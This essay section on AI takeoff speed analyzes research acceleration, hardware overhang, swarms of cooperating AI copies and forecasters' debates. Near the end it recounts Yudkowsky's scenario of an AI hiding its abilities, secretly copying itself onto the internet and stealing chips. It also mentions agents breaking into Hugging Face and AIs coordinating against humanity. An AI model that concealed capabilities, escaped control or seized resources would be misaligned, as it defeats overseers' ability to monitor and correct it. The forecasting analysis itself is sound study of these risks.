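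The "slow corporations" thought experiment suggests that the bottleneck isn't too severe. It describes an AI company with as many chips as a leading developer has today, but far fewer researchers, each working at a fraction of normal speed. Each researcher would have more chips than anyone does now, yet most people would expect the company to make much slower progress. If having fewer and slower researchers would slow progress that much, having more and faster ones should speed it up a lot, unless today's companies happen to have just enough research labor already.

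That may be less of a coincidence than it sounds, because a sensible company divides its budget between salaries and chips so that it isn't badly short of either. Starting from that balance, dividing the number of researchers by a large factor hurts more than multiplying it by the same factor helps. The thought experiment is good evidence that extra labor has some value, but it can't show how far the benefit extends. It also changes the number of researchers and their speed at the same time, and these are worth different amounts in a swarm.

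The number of chips won't stay fixed forever, either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

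An explosion could therefore happen even if λ is below β in software research alone. Growth can also be extremely fast without an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which is far from meeting the condition for the basic loop to explode. But with a rapidly growing population of AI researchers, technology still improves about 50-fold in a decade, which would normally take more than 300 years.

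Loops that involve factories and power plants are slower than those that involve only software, so they matter more for a takeoff of years than for one of months. Trammell's objection also applies to the slower loops. He says none of the models economists and AI forecasters have used so far include parallelization technology.

### Measured acceleration in 2026

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

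METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

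*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labor. Growth in computing power didn't speed up, so better algorithms must have provided all the extra progress, and they must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If chips and labor matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold.

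Cotra stresses that this means researchers who work ten times as fast, not teams ten times as large, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. At Ord's exponents for swarms, matching a tenfold speedup with parallel workers would take 27 to 100 times as many workers. If Cotra is right, the losses from parallel work have not stopped AI from doubling the pace of research at a leading company.

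Limits on parallel work could still slow progress later, because today's populations of agents are small compared with those in the forecasts. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of its human researchers. That is far short of the millions of AI researchers who might have nothing useful to do under Trammell's ceiling.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the METR result also counts against the most extreme view about chips, that extra labor barely helps unless the supply of computing grows faster too. But the result doesn't test the more moderate view he finds plausible, that chips limit the speedup to several times today's pace. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, though "far from inevitable".

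Naam had reached a more skeptical conclusion six weeks before METR published. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but saw no sign of runaway acceleration and calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September, found a smaller gap. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from engineers' reports that the actual figure was about 9%, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong, and they thought it was getting stronger.

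METR's finding is a serious problem for the view that progress isn't accelerating, but it doesn't refute Naam's main claim. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of research as AI takes over people's work. The pace would then stop rising once little was left to take over. Ord's scenario also begins with a period of acceleration that ends at a faster but steady rate.

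In the explosive case of the growth equation, the growth rate doubles halfway to the point where growth becomes infinite. If Anthropic's pace doubled over one year because of such a loop, that point would be about one more year away. But there may be no such point if the doubling was a single jump from handing work to AI.

We may not be able to tell these possibilities apart in time by measuring the pace of progress. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer, who sees every improvement as it happens, could distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. If each improvement is 10% and the exponents are those they take from Chan and colleagues, their formula implies that the observer would need to see about 30 improvements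 to keep the risk of error at 5%. In their 17-month example, that takes about 11 months.

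## Could many cooperating AIs take off faster than a single mind?

Building a superintelligence from many cooperating AIs could speed up takeoff, although the case for a slow takeoff treats division into parts as a handicap. If a large enough group of human-level AIs is superintelligent, nobody has to invent a single superhuman AI. A developer that has trained one AI as good as a human expert can copy it, and then only has to organize the copies.

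This reversed argument has premises too:

1. A large group of human-level AIs can be superintelligent even if none of its members is.
2. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can soon run enough copies.
3. Organizing the copies takes less time than inventing a superhuman mind.

If all of these conditions hold, a group takes off before a single mind does. If any of them fails, the developer can still train a better model. Trying the group first delays that only if running the copies takes chips away from training.

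### How many ordinary minds would it take?

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of human-level AIs could be superhuman at most research or only at tasks that divide easily. Their definition of superintelligence requires the group to do in one year what tens of thousands of experts, say 30,000, could do in ten. If AI copies are as good as the experts and lose as much efficiency by working in parallel, 30,000 copies would also need ten years. Copies that think ten times as fast would meet the target. For copies at human speed, Ord's exponents for swarms imply that a tenfold speedup takes 27 to 100 times as many copies, or about 0.8 to 3 million. No one has tested these exponents on swarms anywhere near that large.

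Having more minds doesn't always make up for having less able ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, played against the rest of the world. Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analyzed them and voted, but Kasparov won. The work of choosing a chess move can't be divided among thousands of people, so most of the crowd could add little except votes. Research is easier to divide, but a research problem that depends on one difficult insight may not be.

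Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AIs trained on human writing can only recombine concepts people already have. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. They suggest that a group might become superintelligent even if this barrier kept every member at human level. That may be right for work that needs speed and volume, but it is hard to see how a million copies could form a new concept if none of them can do so alone.

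### Hardware left over from training

The second premise relies on the fact that training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A training run has to process trillions of tokens within months, while a single copy generates perhaps a few dozen tokens a second. When training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies at once. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, because the hardware for a large population of AIs already exists when the first one is ready.

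A rough formula gives the size of that population. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much computing as in ordinary use. If a developer trains a model on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds, and each copy then writes $v$ tokens a second, the chips can run about

$$\frac{3D}{vT}$$

copies. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs proportionally more both to train and to run. With 15 trillion tokens, 100 days of training and 40 tokens a second, the formula gives 130,000 copies. A developer that did the same training in 10 days, on ten times as many chips, could run 1.3 million.

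Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the number of copies in the "millions" in 2024. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computers.

The formula counts calculations but not memory, which can be scarcer. If the text that each running copy keeps in memory took up a terabyte, a million copies would fill the memory of more than ten million chips with 80 gigabytes each. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an estimate, based on the supply of memory, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones. By comparison, the world has roughly ten million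 human researchers. But no one company owns all those chips, and they are also needed for other work.

### When the first copies are expensive

Ord is the main critic of the idea that millions of copies of a human-level AI will be available on the first day. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it think longer about each task instead of training a larger one. If they reach human level by using 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the original number at 1% of the speed. The first human-level AI might then cost more than the people it could replace. In that case, researchers would have some time to study it and show it to governments before it had much effect.

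*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* makes a similar objection to Karnofsky's older claim that the first developer could run several hundred million copies for a year. OpenAI's o3 model, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 per task. If the first human-level AIs are that expensive, a collective superintelligence is less likely to come first, and a quality superintelligence is slightly more likely to.

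How long the shortage would last depends on how fast computing gets cheaper and more plentiful. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending, and algorithms that need a third of the computing for the same result. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Over a decade, that would be a 10-billion-fold increase, enough to run more AIs than there are people for each AI running today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AIs grows 25-fold a year, because it puts the yearly improvement in the efficiency of running them at 10-fold. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least 4-fold a year even if spending stopped growing.

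| Copies a developer can run at first | Years until it can run a million, at 4-fold growth a year | At 10-fold | At 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ord's hundredfold reduction moves a developer up one row, a delay of between 1.4 and 3.3 years. That is long compared with most estimates of how much coordination would delay a swarm. A population that grows from 10,000 to a million over two years also gives more warning than one that starts at a million. But the shortage is temporary, because AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and at that rate a $3,000 task would cost less than $20 after two years.

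Thinking that takes a lot of computation can also be used to train a system to need less computation later. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. The system began with a network that proposed moves by something like intuition. Two copies of the system then played 25,000 games, calling the network thousands of times to search through possible moves and replies, which made them much stronger than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, so that it could quickly approximate what had taken a slow search, and then repeated the process with the improved network.

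A developer might train the next model on the best work of a swarm of 10,000 agents. If that model could do by itself what had taken the whole group, the work would no longer require coordination between agents. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check which results are good enough to learn from. In other kinds of research, where results are harder to check, the next model may also learn the group's mistakes.

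### Specialization that pays for itself

Groups might also speed up their own improvement. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to improve itself, each with a parallel in human history. AIs can write better code and designs for their successors, which parallels genetic evolution. They can produce proofs, tools and other data that later AIs learn from, as human culture does. They can also improve cooperatively, by specializing within a group so that it does the same work with fewer resources. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with every physics book available to him. The group then uses the freed resources to add members and specialize further.

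Adding agents to a team gives a one-time gain, but gains from repeated specialization could compound. Suppose each round lets a group do 10% more work on the same chips. After 25 rounds, the group does about 11 times as much work. But if each round gains only half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

There is little evidence yet that AI groups are in the first situation. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialization among today's agents is often superficial, because developers usually just give copies of one general model different instructions. Most of the benefit of using many agents seems to come from running them in parallel. People gain a lot from specializing because each profession takes years to learn and nobody can master them all. A language model has already learned law, medicine and programming, so a copy gains far less from doing only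 legal work. Developers could retrain copies on a single field, but copies with different weights can't all use the same updates.

### How long does learning to organize take?

People needed centuries to learn how to run large organizations. Italian merchants were keeping double-entry accounts by about 1300, companies with tradable shares appeared around 1600, and layers of salaried managers became common only with the railroads of the 19th century. If AIs had to repeat anything like this slow process, the third premise would fail. But they start with the written record of what worked, and they can try out a new arrangement in hours, while a company might need years.

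In *The Dot and the Swarm* (October 2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, concludes that organizing work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". He says he was wrong to expect that making agents work well as a group would take careful design, much like building a company, and that people would need time to figure it out. He had underestimated what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that methods people design by hand tend to lose to general learning methods that use more computing power.

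Mollick's main evidence is the OpenAI swarm that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Its human managers gave it very little structure, and the agents within each group decided whom to message and about what. In a smaller example of his own, Mollick asked OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm and evaluate ideas for an article, and it started three agents. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers), it started thirteen and handled the rest.

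A management scholar's change of mind carries some weight, because the belief he gave up made his own field more important. The swarm shows that agents can organize themselves well enough to solve a hard problem within days, so the centuries that people took are a poor guide to how long agents need. We don't know how efficiently the agents organized themselves, because nobody ran the same agents under a carefully designed structure for comparison. Agents may also need an organization to do more than pass on good ideas when they must decide which of several promising research programs to abandon.

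Two months later, Mollick (2026) described a different problem in *The Organizational AI Gap*. He reports that small teams in many companies have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the companies around them struggle to adapt. He calls AI a "single-player" technology because a company that gives 10,000 people each a powerful AI just has 10,000 private accounts. He cites a study in which Google researchers put an AI teammate on more than 20 teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but it also bothered senior people with minor problems and posted a link to an unfinished poster that the poster's owner hadn't wanted anyone to see.

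The two articles are compatible, because the agents that coordinated well were working with other agents, while the ones that blundered were working with people, whose unwritten rules they didn't understand. A takeoff that depends on ordinary companies could therefore be slow even if swarms of agents organize themselves quickly. A takeoff that happens mostly among agents doing AI research inside an AI developer would avoid much of this friction.

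### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety institute MIRI, debated on their shared blog in 2008 whether that would put one developer far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected growth to be spread over many systems. He argued that most progress consists of many small innovations, and that a project that trades tools and ideas with others usually outgrows one that makes everything itself. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world. He also pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools. The laboratory invented the computer mouse, which other people then used too.

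Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the others. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he described how this might happen, as one possibility among many. A laboratory uses its AI to build a better AI, which is good at rebuilding itself. The excited staff give it ten times as many chips, and it becomes general enough to realize that it should hide its abilities. It then secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and the copy steals more chips and reaches superintelligence.

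Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions hardly depend on what a superintelligence is made of. The AI in Yudkowsky's story could be one mind or a million copies in one organization, and Hanson's economy could consist of companies that each own a single large mind. The crux is how quickly ideas spread compared with how quickly the leader improves. The growth equation illustrates this with λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 1 per year. If a rival is three months behind and the two projects share nothing, the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's after one year, 3 times after four years, and 7.6 times after four and a half. If the rival can copy every advance within a month, that last ratio falls to about 2.2.

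Composition does affect how much an advantage in chips helps. If λ is 0.6, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips can do a quarter as much research, because the leader's extra agents get in each other's way. Losses from parallel work therefore help smaller rivals keep up. Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, though the share held by OpenAI and Anthropic could grow considerably in the next few years.

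### Would anyone see it coming?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a slow takeoff, in the sense that he expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world.

Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI, but not that it would have nearly as much impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while developers try to make every AI useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because evolution had come across a small design change that made many abilities possible at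 once, which showed that such changes exist and that AI developers could come across one too.

The chimpanzee example also supports quality over quantity, since no number of cooperating chimpanzees would build a nuclear power plant. It is evidence against reaching superintelligence by combining many models that still lack some important ability. It doesn't count against the group in the reversed argument, whose members are as capable as humans, because humans built nuclear plants by cooperating.

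Developments in 2026 look more like Christiano's picture. AI doubled the pace of work at a leading developer and solved famous mathematical problems well before anyone had a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky also predicted precursors, and he expected regulation and habit to keep them from affecting the economy much. The struggling companies Mollick describes fit that expectation fairly well.

Running many copies of an AI could make takeoff more or less sudden, depending on how much hardware is available when the first human-level model is ready. If there is enough for a million copies, a small improvement in one model produces a very large change in what its developer can do. If there is only enough for a few, the number of copies and their effects grow with the supply of computing.

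### Services and coalitions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which AI is a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources. Some services develop new ones. The whole collection could reach superintelligent ability, and even improve itself quickly, without any one system that rewrites its own code or pursues its own goals in the world.

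Drexler's view therefore gives reason to expect a takeoff without a single agent in charge, but no particular reason to expect a slow one. It also assumes that the services stay separate. So far, though, companies have found it easier to train one general model and have it play every role, so a web of services might run on copies of two or three models. The services could still have many owners, but they would share the same blind spots and any bad motives.

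Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that separate AIs with different values will probably get better at coordinating gradually, and at different rates. He is responding to the worry that AIs will coordinate so perfectly that they suddenly act as one against humanity. If coordination improves gradually, power should also become concentrated gradually, and people could notice the harms and pull back before they became extreme. Barnett expects people to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do, and still far from perfectly. Until then, he argues, even AIs that coordinate well among themselves would usually gain more by trading and obeying the law than by fighting.

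Barnett's argument for a gradual process is plausible for AIs that belong to different owners, which have to learn whom to trust and build ways to enforce agreements. Trust between a thousand companies' AIs may well grow slowly enough for people to watch. The argument is much weaker for copies of one model, which can get a common goal from a single instruction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face organized themselves within days. The developer that trains the first human-level model could have a million copies that already work together, and Barnett's gradual process would have to start with those copies.
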